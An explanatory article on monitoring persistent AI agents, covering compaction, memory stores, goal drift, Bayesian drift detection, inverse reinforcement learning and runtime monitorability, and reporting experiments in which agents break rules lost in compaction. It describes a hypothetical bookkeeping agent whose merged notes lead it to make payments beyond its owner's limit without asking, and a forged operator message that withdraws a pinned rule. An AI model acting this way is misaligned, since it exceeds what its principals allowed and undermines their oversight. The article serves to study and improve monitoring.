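# Monitoring AI agents whose memory and objectives change over time

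## What changes inside a running agent and what a monitor sees

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, taking many actions towards a task instead of giving a single answer. Agents write software, handle customers' mail and process invoices. Some work for days without a break or return to the same job every morning. A monitor is a person, a program or another model that reads an agent's record and raises alarms. Monitoring is simplest when the agent hasn't changed since it was tested. But an agent that keeps notes, saves procedures or takes messages from other agents changes as it works, and much of that change never shows up in its actions.

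### The agent loop

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it by what it decides: what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state goes, when a run may stop. For Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, it is simply everything in the agent except the model. They read the source code of eleven harnesses, nearly all of them for coding, in versions from July 2026. (For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they worked from a circulated copy of the source.)

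One pass through the loop goes roughly like this:

1. The harness assembles the context, which is the text the model can read when it chooses its next action. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, this includes general instructions, a list of tools, a description of what the agent may touch, the user's standing instructions, the working directory and finally the request itself, as Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains. Each message has a role, and the roles rank in priority: system, developer, user, assistant.
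2. The model reads the context and produces either a final reply or a request to use a tool.
3. The harness runs the tool and appends the result to the context.
4. The harness checks whether the context has grown too long, and shortens it if so. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness in which this check is a phase of its own, just before the loop starts again.

Somewhere along the way the agent, or a process in the background, may also save something for later.

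OpenAI designed Codex so that each request stands alone. The harness resends the whole history every time, and the model keeps nothing between calls. The agent's only record of its past is what the harness includes in the model's context, so two copies of the same model with different contexts can behave like two different agents.

An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its observations, reasoning and actions. The transcript is the stored record of the trajectory, and it can be incomplete. In Bolin's example, Codex receives the model's reasoning as a short readable summary plus an encrypted block. Gemini CLI, Google's equivalent, leaves the model's thinking out of the saved history, according to Barbaste and colleagues. A monitor that works from such files can see all of the agent's actions but only some, or none, of the reasoning behind them.

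### Compaction and memory stores

Every model has a limit on how much text it can read at once, and long tasks reach that limit. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of the context with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep running. Seven of the eleven harnesses in the source-code study do this automatically when the context passes a threshold. Gemini CLI compacts once the history exceeds half of the model's limit and keeps the most recent 30% word for word. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) documents a default trigger of 150,000 tokens on Anthropic's developer platform (a token is a word or a piece of one). The platform also offers a milder option that replaces old tool results with a placeholder but keeps the record of the agent's calls.

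Compaction changes an agent's state without any action in the outside world. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that aggressive compaction can drop details that turn out to matter later, though how often this happens has to be tested by experiment. What a monitor can recover afterwards depends on the harness. Hermes, an open-source harness, closes the session at each compaction and opens a new one that links back to the old, so the original text survives. Codex gets back a list of items, including an encrypted one that Bolin says carries the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Someone outside OpenAI can see that a compaction took place but cannot read what that item preserved.

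A memory store holds notes, facts, preferences or skills outside the context for later retrieval. In early versions, developers set rules for saving and retrieving memories that the agent could not change. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer kind, in which the agent itself chooses to add, update, delete or retrieve memories. The contents change, and the store's organisation and the policy for managing it can change too. The paper offers a conceptual framework and tests no system, but it names two ways such memory can go wrong without an attacker: semantic drift, in which repeated summarising gradually distorts a fact, and procedural drift, in which the agent reinforces a poor way of working by reusing it.

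Products differ in who writes the agent's memory. In Codex, a background process extracts memories from recent sessions, and a sub-agent then consolidates them in a restricted environment without human approval. Gemini CLI lets the model edit its own memory files directly, but it sends procedures extracted from old transcripts to an inbox, where the user decides whether to apply them. Hermes keeps two small files, of at most 2,200 and 1,375 characters, and loads them as a fixed copy when a session starts. A note saved during a session therefore joins the standing part of the context only in the next session, and an evaluator who tests the agent before then may miss its effect.

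### Where the state is

Persistent state is the agent's memory plus anything else carried over from earlier steps or sessions that can affect what the agent does next. The table lists the main places this state is kept. The speeds are rough guides to ordinary use and may vary by product.

| Where the state lives | What changes it | How fast | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Messages, tool calls and results; text that the harness adds or clears | At every step | A near-complete record if the harness saves it; reasoning is often missing or abridged |
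| Summaries | Compaction | Whenever the context fills, sometimes several times a day | The new summary and perhaps a boundary marker; the older text only if the harness keeps it |
| Memory store | Edits by the agent, a background process or the user | Several times a session, or between sessions | The current entries; earlier versions only if the store keeps a history |
| Skills and workflows | The agent saves a procedure that worked; people install or revise one | Over days or weeks | A file, which may lack any link to the run that produced it |
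| Permissions and credentials | User approvals, operator settings, expiry or withdrawal | Irregularly; one approval can last for months | A rule or setting, often with no record of which later actions relied on it |
| Open commitments | The agent starts, finishes or drops a task; circumstances change | Over hours to weeks | Task lists and scheduled triggers inside; payments, messages and files outside |
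| Model weights | The provider or operator trains or replaces the model | Usually between runs, at a new release | A version name, if the provider gives one |
| Records shared with other agents | Any agent with permission to write | At any time, even while this agent is idle | Entries in the shared store, absent from this agent's transcript until it reads them |

Permissions deserve more attention in discussions of agent memory. Mistral Vibe, another coding harness, keeps a user's "always allow" approvals from one session to the next. OpenCode turns such an approval into a pattern, so approving one command also approves later commands of the same form. The set of actions an agent can take without asking can therefore grow while its notes and instructions stay exactly the same. Codex does better in one respect. If the user changes the permission settings mid-conversation, it appends a message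 with the new settings and leaves the old one in place, so a reader of the transcript can see when the settings changed.

Commitments pose a different problem because a half-finished purchase, for example, is recorded partly in the agent's task list and partly in someone else's system. OpenCode can restore the conversation and files to an earlier step, but that does not recall an email already sent.

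Sub-agents add a blind spot even without a shared store. Anthropic describes sub-agents that may use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. A monitor that reads only the main agent's transcript sees the summary but not the search behind it.

### Why one test no longer covers the agent

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on persistent agents, argues for treating all this as one problem. It begins with ordinary agents, which take a task, work on it, return a result and reset. Because nothing survives the reset, safety can be judged one episode at a time. If the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised, the agent is behaving well, regardless of its history.

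Under one definition, an always-on agent is one whose policy at time *t* depends on state it accumulated before *t*, beyond the current prompt or task. Its identity persists across restarts, and it owns durable state that it can change and use in later actions. The definition doesn't depend on how long the agent runs, so it includes an agent that runs once a day and reads its notes but excludes one that runs around the clock and wipes everything between requests.

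The single-episode argument fails for such an agent. If an attacker plants a false instruction in the agent's memory during an ordinary exchange in March, and the agent acts on it in May, an inspector will find no harmful action in the March session and only a clean prompt and authorised tools in the May session. Neither inspection covers the memory record that links the two sessions, which is where the fault lies. Inspecting each session separately also misses faults with innocent causes, such as an out-of-date preference or a credential that still works after the user's consent has ended.

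Tests of single episodes are still useful because they measure what the agent does from a given starting state. But a pass on Monday doesn't show that the agent is safe on Friday, unless somebody can show that its state on Friday is relevantly similar to the one tested.

To make stored state open to inspection, Ding and colleagues ask six questions of any item in it:

- Authority: who or what permits this item to influence an action?
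- Scope: for which user, task, tool, period or group may the agent use it?
- Mutability: can anyone revise it, replace it, let it fade or lock it?
- Provenance: which source, date and chain of alterations produced it?
- Recoverability: can someone roll back the item, what the agent derived from it and the decisions it led to?
- Actionability: is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment the agent can execute?

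The questions overlap, according to the survey. Provenance often provides the evidence for authority, and an executable procedure needs stronger safeguards than an isolated fact. The questions are useful because ordinary memory tests don't cover most of them. For example, an agent can recall a user's preference perfectly but be wrong to act on it because the user withdrew it last week.

Ding and colleagues then coded 435 works by the operations and questions each one addresses, allowing several labels per work. Retrieval appears in 269 works, writing in 200, auditing in 88, forgetting in 66 and rollback in 27. None of the works reports how well an agent recovered after its state went bad, or what resources recovery took. Authority is the least common of the six questions, appearing in 72 works. So the research they gathered focuses much more on storing and retrieving state than on governing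 or undoing it.

The corpus is a scoped selection of works, so its counts don't measure how many papers exist in the field as a whole. Eight of the search rounds, which added 171 works, deliberately targeted governance, rollback, deletion and neighbouring topics. Rollback stayed rare even so, which makes it less likely that the searchers simply looked in the wrong place. Two coders agreed fairly well on a blind sample of 236 works (0.82 for the operations, 0.74 for the six questions). The share of works that touch on auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, a year that is still incomplete, so the imbalance is shrinking.

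A harder objection is that the imbalance may be sensible, since much of an agent's state is disposable and a wrong cached plan can easily be overwritten. The survey allows for this by limiting its claim to state that is both retained and consequential, and it offers a pilot evaluation protocol for such state. That limit seems right, but it means the gap between 269 and 27 measures an imbalance in research attention, not the amount of danger in deployed systems.

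### Assigned and pursued objectives

Stored state matters to a monitor mainly because it can change what the agent is working towards. The assigned objective is the goal, including its limits, that the operator or user gave the agent. The pursued objective is the goal that best explains the agent's behavior. Goal drift is a growing gap between the two during use.

The assigned objective is written down, but often in pieces across the operator's instructions, a configuration file, and the user's earlier remarks. Compaction can paraphrase any of these, so Mistral Vibe puts the user's earlier messages back into the context alongside the summary. A monitor has to infer the pursued objective because it is not written down anywhere. The agent's own statement of its goal is one piece of evidence to weigh.

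Change alone does not indicate a problem. If a user tells a travel-booking agent to stop looking for flights and book a train, the assigned objective changes and the agent should pursue the new one. An alarm that compares today's behaviour with last week's will still go off, even though this adaptation is legitimate. It is easier to miss an agent that keeps following a preference the user has retracted, because its behaviour stays the same while the objective it pursues no longer matches the assigned one.

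Slow accumulation falls between these cases. Ding and colleagues discuss research on how routine exchanges weaken an agent's habit of asking for confirmation. In their example, over many turns, an agent comes to treat a preference for fast checkout as permission to skip confirmation on a purchase. Each exchange looks harmless, and the user never gave that permission. A monitor cannot distinguish this from a real change of instructions by behaviour alone. It also needs to know who changed the assignment, when, and in what words.

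### A bookkeeping agent on days 1, 10 and 30

In an invented example, a small firm has an agent that pays suppliers. Its assigned objective is to pay invoices that match an order, and to ask the owner before paying any above €1,000.

On day 1, the context holds these instructions and fourteen invoices. The memory store is empty, there are no saved procedures, and the owner must confirm every transfer made with the payment tool. The action log shows that the agent read fourteen invoices, paid twelve and asked the owner two questions. Anyone with the log and the instructions can check every step, and the agent appears to be pursuing the objective it was assigned.

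On day 4, the agent asked about a €1,240 invoice from Hallam, a paper supplier, and the owner answered: "Hallam is fine, pay it." The agent saved a note: "Hallam approved, no need to ask." On day 6, the owner raised the limit to €2,000 for all suppliers. On day 8, tired of the prompts, she chose "always allow" for the payment tool. By day 10, the harness has compacted the context four times, and the log records a payment of €1,600 to Hallam with no question asked. A monitor that still uses the original limit raises a false alarm, because the owner has changed the task, while a monitor with the new limit correctly passes the payment. But the log doesn't show that the agent now has two reasons to pay Hallam without asking, or that one of them, the saved note, misreads approval of a single invoice as approval of any amount.

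By day 30, a background process has merged several such notes into one that reads "Regular suppliers: pay without asking." The agent has also saved a month-end procedure that pays all regular suppliers in a single batch. The limit is still €2,000. The log records 41 payments and no questions. One of the payments is €2,600 to Orme, another regular supplier. After the owner raised the limit, no regular supplier sent a bill above it until the morning of day 30, so the logs from day 11 to day 29 would have been the same without the faulty notes.

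A monitor that checks amounts will flag the €2,600 payment, but it cannot tell from the action log whether anything went wrong, or what. The owner may have exempted Orme in a conversation that the log leaves out. The agent may still be pursuing its original objective, but with a false record of what the owner allowed. Or its objective may have become something like "clear the invoices without disturbing the owner". The payment looks the same in all three cases, but the first calls for no action, the second for correcting the agent's note, and the third for taking the agent out of service.

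The survey's questions are more useful here because they are about the note rather than the payment. The note's authority came from a reply about one invoice, and its scope should have been limited to that invoice. The merge removed its provenance. The note began as a record of one approval and became part of a routine that moves money. Recovery is the worst problem. Deleting the Hallam note on day 30 would change nothing, because the merged note and the month-end procedure each carry the error independently. The log also does not link any payment to the note behind it.

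## What theory says about inferring hidden state from behaviour

The €2,600 payment to Orme was consistent with three different explanations of the bookkeeping agent's behaviour, and the action log did not contain enough information to tell which was correct. The same problem arises with any system whose behaviour depends on something an observer cannot see. Part of the difficulty is mathematical, and a better monitor reading the same log would not remove that part.

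### The agent as a system with hidden state

Write sₜ for the agent's persistent state at step t, context included. At each step the agent receives an observation oₜ, such as an invoice or a tool result, takes an action aₜ and moves to a new state:

aₜ ~ π(a | sₜ, oₜ)

sₜ₊₁ ~ T(s | sₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from". The policy π gives the probability of each action. The transition rule T covers everything that changes the state, including compaction and edits to memory. A monitor with the action log sees the actions and perhaps the observations, but not the state sₜ.

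Two agents in different states produce the same log as long as they meet only situations that both states handle the same way. After the owner raised the limit, the bookkeeping agent's faulty notes did not affect its log until the Orme invoice arrived. A hidden difference like this can grow before it shows up in the log.

A long quiet stretch in a log is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart make this point about computer systems in general. Runtime verification checks a system against stated requirements while it runs. A recorded execution usually contains only some of the system's variables, so seeing the same recorded state twice doesn't show that the whole system has returned to an earlier state and can repeat itself indefinitely.

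Some hidden faults show up eventually and others never do. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, illustrates this with small imaginary systems that emit a steady signal and may suffer an error the observer cannot see. In one, the signal changes permanently two steps after the error. In another, the signal is certain to change, but the delay has no upper limit, so no fixed waiting period is long enough. In a third, the signal stays the same after the error, so an observer who watches only that signal can never detect the fault. Bollig calls a system diagnosable if, whenever a fault occurs, the observer eventually knows that it did. This depends on how the system works and on what the observer can see, so recording one more variable can make an undiagnosable system diagnosable.

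### Updating on evidence of drift

Most evidence about a working agent is less clear-cut than a changed signal. Simplify the hidden state to two possibilities, drifted and sound, and suppose the monitor sees an action a. Bayes' rule gives

P(drifted | a) = P(a | drifted) × P(drifted) / P(a)

and the same expression with "sound" in place of "drifted". Dividing one by the other removes P(a):

P(drifted | a) / P(sound | a) = [P(drifted) / P(sound)] × [P(a | drifted) / P(a | sound)]

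After each action, the monitor multiplies the odds that the agent has drifted by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the action if the agent has drifted divided by its probability if the agent is sound. The monitor calculates each ratio given the observations and actions that came before.

The amount of evidence the monitor needs depends heavily on the ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor starts with a 1% probability of drift, which is odds of 1 to 99, and watches ten actions that are each twice as likely if the agent has drifted. The odds become 1,024 to 99, and the probability of drift rises to about 91%. With a ratio of 1.1, ten actions multiply the odds by only 2.59, and the probability reaches about 2.6%. The monitor would need 73 such actions to reach 91%. With a ratio of 1, as with the bookkeeping agent from day 11 to day 29, the probability stays at 1% however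 long the monitor watches.

A monitor is unlikely to see ten suspicious actions in a row, though. Suppose a drifted agent skips a confirmation 20% of the time and one that hasn't drifted skips it 10% of the time. Each skip doubles the odds that the agent has drifted, but each confirmation multiplies them by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Ten decisions by a drifted agent would typically include two skips and eight confirmations, which together raise the probability of drift from 1% to only about 1.6%. Related actions also provide less evidence than separate ones. If one decision to run a month-end batch produces ten payments, they provide roughly as much evidence as a single payment.

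The starting probability also matters. If it is 0.1% instead of 1%, the ten actions with a ratio of 2 each raise it to about 51%. This is one reason a monitor watching many agents, most of them sound, can raise many false alarms.

### When the state can change during the run

So far the agent has been either drifted or sound throughout. Now let it switch. Before each action, a sound agent drifts with probability d, and a drifted agent returns to its assigned objective with probability r, perhaps because the owner corrects a note. If p is the current probability of drift, the monitor first adjusts it to

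p′ = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)d

and then applies the likelihood ratio as before.

With d = 0.1% and r = 9.9%, the long-run share of drifted agents stays at 1%. The ten actions with a ratio of 2 bring the probability to about 75% instead of 91%, because the agent may have changed since the earlier ones. If the next actions carry no information, the estimate falls to about 27% after ten of them, 10% after twenty and 4% after thirty, because each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1%.

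If drift is permanent (r = 0), evidence that the agent has drifted remains valid, but evidence that it is sound still becomes less reliable over time. Suppose a perfect test shows that the agent is sound, and it then has a 0.1% chance of drifting before each action. After 1,000 uninformative actions, which an agent working around the clock could take within days, the probability that it has drifted is 63%.

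A monitor that assumes a fixed state makes the opposite mistake and gives old evidence too much weight. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that the agent has drifted, then sees 100 actions that are each half as likely from a drifted agent as from one that hasn't drifted. The agent then drifts, and every later action is twice as likely from a drifted agent. This monitor needs 107 new actions to put the probability of drift above 50%. A monitor that allows for a 0.1% chance of permanent drift before each action needs nine, but a short run of odd but innocent actions also moves its estimate further.

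### Why behaviour underdetermines objectives

An operator would rather know what an agent is now pursuing than only that it has drifted. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with inferring this from behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each situation, and an optimal agent acts to collect as much reward as possible over time. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the reverse problem of finding the reward function from optimal behaviour. They found that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

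Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the underlying theorem for a world with finitely many situations. Let R be a list of the rewards for arriving in each one. Let P be the table of probabilities of moving between situations under the observed policy, and Pₐ the same table if the agent always took action a. The observed policy is optimal for R exactly when, for every action a,

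(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γP)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each situation if it follows its policy. The inequality therefore means that the agent could not gain in any situation by taking action a once and then returning to its usual policy. Every R that satisfies the inequality for all actions is a possible objective.

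An R of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because an agent that is indifferent to everything has no reason to act differently. Multiplying R by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which actions it favours. Amin and Singh regard these ambiguities as unavoidable but superficial. The ambiguity that matters to a monitor is between rewards that favour the same actions in one environment but different actions in another. For example, "pay by the owner's rules" and "clear the invoices without disturbing the owner" favour the same actions until an invoice exceeds the limit.

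Observing more behaviour of the same kind doesn't remove all ambiguity about an agent's objective. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies the ambiguity that remains even with infinite data. It notes that some of this ambiguity is harmless, since someone who only wants to compute the best policy can use any reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Similarly, a monitor doesn't need to distinguish two objectives that lead to the same actions in every situation the agent will ever meet. But nobody can list those situations in advance for an agent that reads email from strangers.

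Observing the agent in different situations helps. In Amin and Singh's setting, an experimenter chooses several environments and watches the same agent in each. Each environment adds inequalities, and only the reward functions that satisfy all of them remain. If the experimenter can design the environments freely, a small number of them, growing only logarithmically, is enough to recover the reward function up to the superficial differences, unless the agent is indifferent. If the experimenter must choose from a fixed list, picking the most informative environment each time comes close to the best possible choice. For the small firm, the equivalent would have been a test invoice for €2,600 on day 12, with payment blocked. This would have shown more than the next seventeen days of ordinary work.

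Even so, the test invoice would only have shown that something was wrong. Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally, in an environment the experimenter knows, with one fixed reward function. The bookkeeping agent may have had the right objective but a false note about what the owner allowed, and the theorem does not account for false notes. If the objective changes and someone pools behaviour from before and after, the combined inequalities may rule out both objectives. In the worst case, they leave only a reward function that makes the agent indifferent between its actions.

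When several reward functions fit the same behaviour, one option is to add assumptions until only one remains. Ng and Russell, for example, suggest preferring the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) instead describes the whole set of reward functions that fit the data. Considering the whole set seems safer for a monitor, because the choice between correcting the agent's note and taking the agent out of service shouldn't depend on a tie-breaking rule.

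### Requirements that a finite record can settle

An operator can write down requirements and check those instead of guessing at objectives. But some reasonable requirements cannot be checked from any finite record, and computer scientists have identified which ones.

Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, credits Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks with the first formal definition. Take a requirement on a run that could go on for ever, and let u be the finite record so far. There are three possible verdicts:

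- True, if every possible continuation of u satisfies the requirement.
- False, if every possible continuation violates it.
- Inconclusive, if some continuations satisfy it and others violate it.

Pnueli and Zaks call a requirement monitorable after a finite record u if some finite continuation v would make the verdict on uv true or false. A requirement is usually called monitorable without qualification if this holds for every u, so that a verdict always remains possible. Bauer and colleagues call a record "ugly" if no continuation can ever produce a verdict, in which case the monitor can stop.

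| Requirement | Can a finite record prove it broken? | Can a finite record prove it kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Never email outsiders | Yes, one such email is enough | No, the next email could break it |
| Finish the report at some point | No, the agent may still finish it | Yes, once the report exists |
| Always eventually return to the task | No | No |
| Never go more than 30 minutes without working on the task | Yes, once 30 minutes have passed | No |

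"Never email outsiders" is what computer scientists call a safety property. A monitor can raise an alarm at the first offending email, but it can never certify that the agent will always comply. "Always eventually return to the task" means that the agent comes back every time it wanders off. For this property, the record is "ugly" from the first step, meaning that no finite amount of further observation can establish whether the property holds. An agent that has spent a week on something else may return tomorrow, and one that has returned a thousand times may still leave for good.

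Such requirements are common. Bauer and colleagues tried to build monitors for a published collection of 97 formulas based on real specifications and found that 44 were unmonitorable. The collection predates AI agents, so it is weak evidence of how many operators' rules for agents are unmonitorable, but instructions like "keep the customer informed" have the same form.

A requirement can also stop being checkable partway through a run. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives an abstract example that roughly means "either the owner approves before the agent starts, or the agent keeps reporting back for ever". If the approval comes first, the monitor can record a pass. If the agent starts without it, only the reporting requirement remains, and no finite record can show whether the agent meets it.

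Adding a deadline makes the return-to-task rule monitorable. "At every moment, the agent has worked on the task within the last 30 minutes" refers only to the past, so the monitor can evaluate it immediately. Bollig proves that any requirement of this form, "always" followed by a timed condition on the past, is monitorable. The monitor needs its own clock, because if it runs only when a new log entry appears, an agent that stops producing entries will never trigger it. Bollig uses a similar case to show why a monitor may need timeouts.

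Adding the deadline makes the rule stricter. An agent that always returns after 45 minutes satisfies the original rule but breaks the new one. A tight deadline triggers alarms about harmless detours, while a loose one lets a real departure continue longer before it is flagged, and the theory doesn't determine where to set it.

*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* notes that every property of a finite run is monitorable if the monitor can see the run's end, since it can wait and judge the complete record. This works for an agent with a one-hour job, though the verdict may come too late to prevent anything. It does not help with an agent that has no planned end. A monitor can also issue provisional verdicts such as "off task at present", which are useful on a dashboard but do not guarantee that a final verdict will ever follow.

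A more serious gap is that the standard theory assumes the monitor can observe every fact the requirement mentions. The log records an email's recipient, and an address list shows who counts as an outsider. But the log doesn't record whether the agent is "working on the task". Somebody has to judge whether reading a supplier's website is research for the month-end accounts or a distraction, and that judgement has its own likelihood ratio. The deadline removes the need to wait for ever, but somebody still has to interpret what the agent is doing.

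### Reading the state directly

Experiments have to supply two inputs to the Bayesian calculation, the rate at which agents drift and the ratio for each kind of action. Both may vary with the model, the harness and the work. Experiments also have to show whether a fault in an agent's memory eventually changes its actions or can have no visible effect for months.

Reading the memory store shortens the wait, because a note counts as evidence in the same calculation as an action. Suppose 90% of drifted bookkeeping agents hold a note like "Regular suppliers: pay without asking", and 5% of those that haven't drifted do. Finding such a note multiplies the odds of drift by 18 and raises its probability from 1% to about 15%, even if that day's payments provide no evidence. These numbers are again invented, but reading notes allows earlier detection wherever faulty notes come before faulty actions.

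However, the note may not drive the action, because the policy depends on the whole state and the monitor can read only part of it. The harness may never retrieve the note, or the model may read it and still follow the owner's original instruction. An agent that writes its own notes could also keep tidy notes that have little to do with its choices. If drifted and sound agents write the same notes, the ratio is 1 again.

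To find out whether a note affects an agent's behaviour, someone has to change the note. An engineer can copy the agent's state, delete the note from one copy, give both copies the same €2,600 invoice several times and compare how often each asks the owner. If the copy without the note asks more often, the note was affecting the payments. If nothing changes, the note may be irrelevant, or the same rule may survive elsewhere in the state, as it did in the bookkeeping agent's month-end procedure. The engineer would have to delete the rule there too to learn much from the comparison.

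## Experiments on how agents lose or distort what they remember

Several research teams have changed what an agent remembers and checked whether it then acts differently. Their results show memory failing in ordinary ways while the model itself stays the same. Compaction drops a rule, a stored preference affects an unrelated decision, or the agent keeps using an outdated fact.

### Rules lost in compaction

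*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measures how often agents break a rule after a summary of their history leaves it out. Its opening example is an office assistant with a standing rule never to email anyone outside the company. A user asks it to forward a draft contract to an outside lawyer, and it refuses. It then reads files and calls tools until the harness compacts the history into a summary that describes the work but leaves out the rule. When the user asks again, the assistant sends the contract.

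Each test run starts with a message that states a rule. A series of harmless tasks then fills the context, and a final request invites the agent to break the rule. The request includes everything the agent needs, so a refusal can't be due to missing information. The agent answers with a single tool call, which never runs. A program checks the call for the forbidden effect, such as a recipient outside the company's domain, so no model has to judge whether the agent broke the rule.

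Five of the nine tasks use company rules that a model has no reason to follow unless told: no external email, emails in English only, status reports through a set channel, database work in one region only, and no purchase above $100. The other four involve actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting production data or disclosing a customer's social security number. Chen ran each task three times with seven models in seven conditions, for 1,323 runs in total. The conditions were no rule, the rule in full view, the rule followed by compaction, compaction with each of two kinds of deliberate tampering, and a remedy called pinning, with and without tampering.

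No model broke the rule when it was in full view. After one compaction, the overall violation rate was 30%. By model, the rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, 30% for Qwen3.6-27B, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. Agents that never received a rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time. DeepSeek took it more often after compaction (59%) than when it never had the rule (37%). Chen takes this as a sign that losing a rule can be worse than never having it. But with 27 runs per condition, the difference is 16 violations against 10, which could easily be chance.

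Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points on the company rules and by 6 points on the other four tasks. A model trained to refuse to disclose a social security number will usually refuse whether or not the rule is still in its context, so the smaller increase doesn't show that summaries preserved those tasks' rules better. A safety test that covers only rules the model already follows from training would miss most of the violations that compaction causes.

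Chen then had a language model read the compacted contexts from five of the models, including those from the tampering conditions, and judge whether the rule was still there. There were no violations in the 90 runs where the rule had survived, and the violation rate was 38% in the 315 runs where it was gone. Checking for the rule with a keyword search, across all seven models, gave violation rates of 1% and 43%. The 43% is close to the 47% for agents that never had a rule, so an agent that loses a rule seems to behave much like one that never received it.

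### Is the missing rule the cause?

Summaries that keep the rule may also be better in other ways, so comparing them with summaries that lost it doesn't prove that the missing rule caused the violations. Chen therefore edited the summaries directly and tested GLM-5.1 on them. With an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, GLM never broke the rule. With a summary that omitted the rule, it broke it in 60% of runs, and when the rule was put back into the same summary, it never did. This is good evidence that the missing rule caused the violations, though only for one model. The uncompressed result also shows that length alone didn't cause violations at 5,900 tokens, but working agents can reach far longer contexts before compaction.

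In another test, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. The table shows how often each pairing broke the five company rules, with 15 runs per pairing.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM seemed immune in the main experiment, but it broke the rules in about half of the runs when it worked from another model's summary. Its own summaries had protected it. Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failure. That goes a little too far, because DeepSeek broke the rules nearly three times as often as Claude when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. An operator therefore needs to test the summariser and the agent together.

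When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds. This is a concern for agents that run for days.

The rule's position in the context also mattered. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. It raised the violation rate by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool's output. Keeping the oldest message along with the most recent ones also prevented violations, because the rule was in the oldest message. This method would not protect a rule given halfway through a job, like the bookkeeping owner's new limit on day 6.

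### Pinning the rule

Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, keeps a copy of the rule where compaction cannot alter it. After each compaction, the harness puts the rule back word for word and checks that the new context contains it. The pinned text takes about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. With pinning, no model broke a rule in the main experiment. In a separate test with three models, pinned agents still completed 99% of permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague, so they weren't complying by refusing everything. Agents completed 90% when the rule was simply in the context.

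Pinning works only if someone can state the rule as text the harness can quote, so it doesn't cover an understanding that builds up over several conversations. It also failed in 17% of runs when recent text, falsely presented as the operator's, withdrew the rule. Labelling the pinned rule as the operator's and as something no message could override reduced the failure rate to 10%. The model receives both the real rule and the false withdrawal as text, and cannot reliably tell which is genuine. Chen argues that real changes need a separate, trusted channel.

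Legitimate changes need that channel too. If the bookkeeping agent's harness had pinned the €1,000 limit on day 1 and provided no trusted way to replace it, the agent would have kept asking about invoices that its owner no longer wanted to see.

### How far the rates apply

Chen's rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would see, because the experiment deliberately used aggressive compaction, stated each rule only once and then made a request designed to break it. The groups are also small. A larger run with five models found an increase of 37 points (95% interval 31 to 43), but it reused the same nine tasks, so it provides little evidence about other tasks. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and its exact figures need independent replication.

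The general finding has better support. Chen reproduced the effect with LangMem, a published tool for summarising an agent's history. DeepSeek broke the rules in 95% of 20 runs and GLM in 70%. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examines the same failure with a separate benchmark, which adds artificial constraints to public datasets. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) looks at real sessions between users and coding agents, in which compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. That figure measures what the summaries left out, and an agent may never meet a situation in which the missing instruction matters.

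### Preferences that affect unrelated tasks

An agent can also remember a fact correctly but apply it to an unrelated decision. Suppose an agent remembers that its user skims novels. At work, the user asks it to merge a large product catalogue using a tool that can check the data in "quick" or "comprehensive" mode. The agent picks "quick" because of that memory, although how someone reads novels has no bearing on how carefully a company should check its data.

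In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect, which they call tool-drift, in 105 invented work scenarios. Each scenario had three versions. In the first, the agent's memory held only basic facts about the user. The second added five or six neutral memories, and the third instead added the same number of biased ones, which reflected a trait such as impatience, thrift or comfort with risk. The biased memories all came from the user's private life and had no legitimate bearing on the task.

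A rule-based program then counted the important tool settings that moved from their no-memory value to a worse one. If r_b is the share that got worse with biased memories and r_n the share with neutral ones, then

drift = r_b − r_n

Subtracting the neutral rate removes any effect that extra text alone might have. The table shows results with the memories placed directly in the model's instructions.

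| Model | Worse settings, neutral memories | Worse settings, biased memories | Drift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0% | 83.0% | 78.0 |
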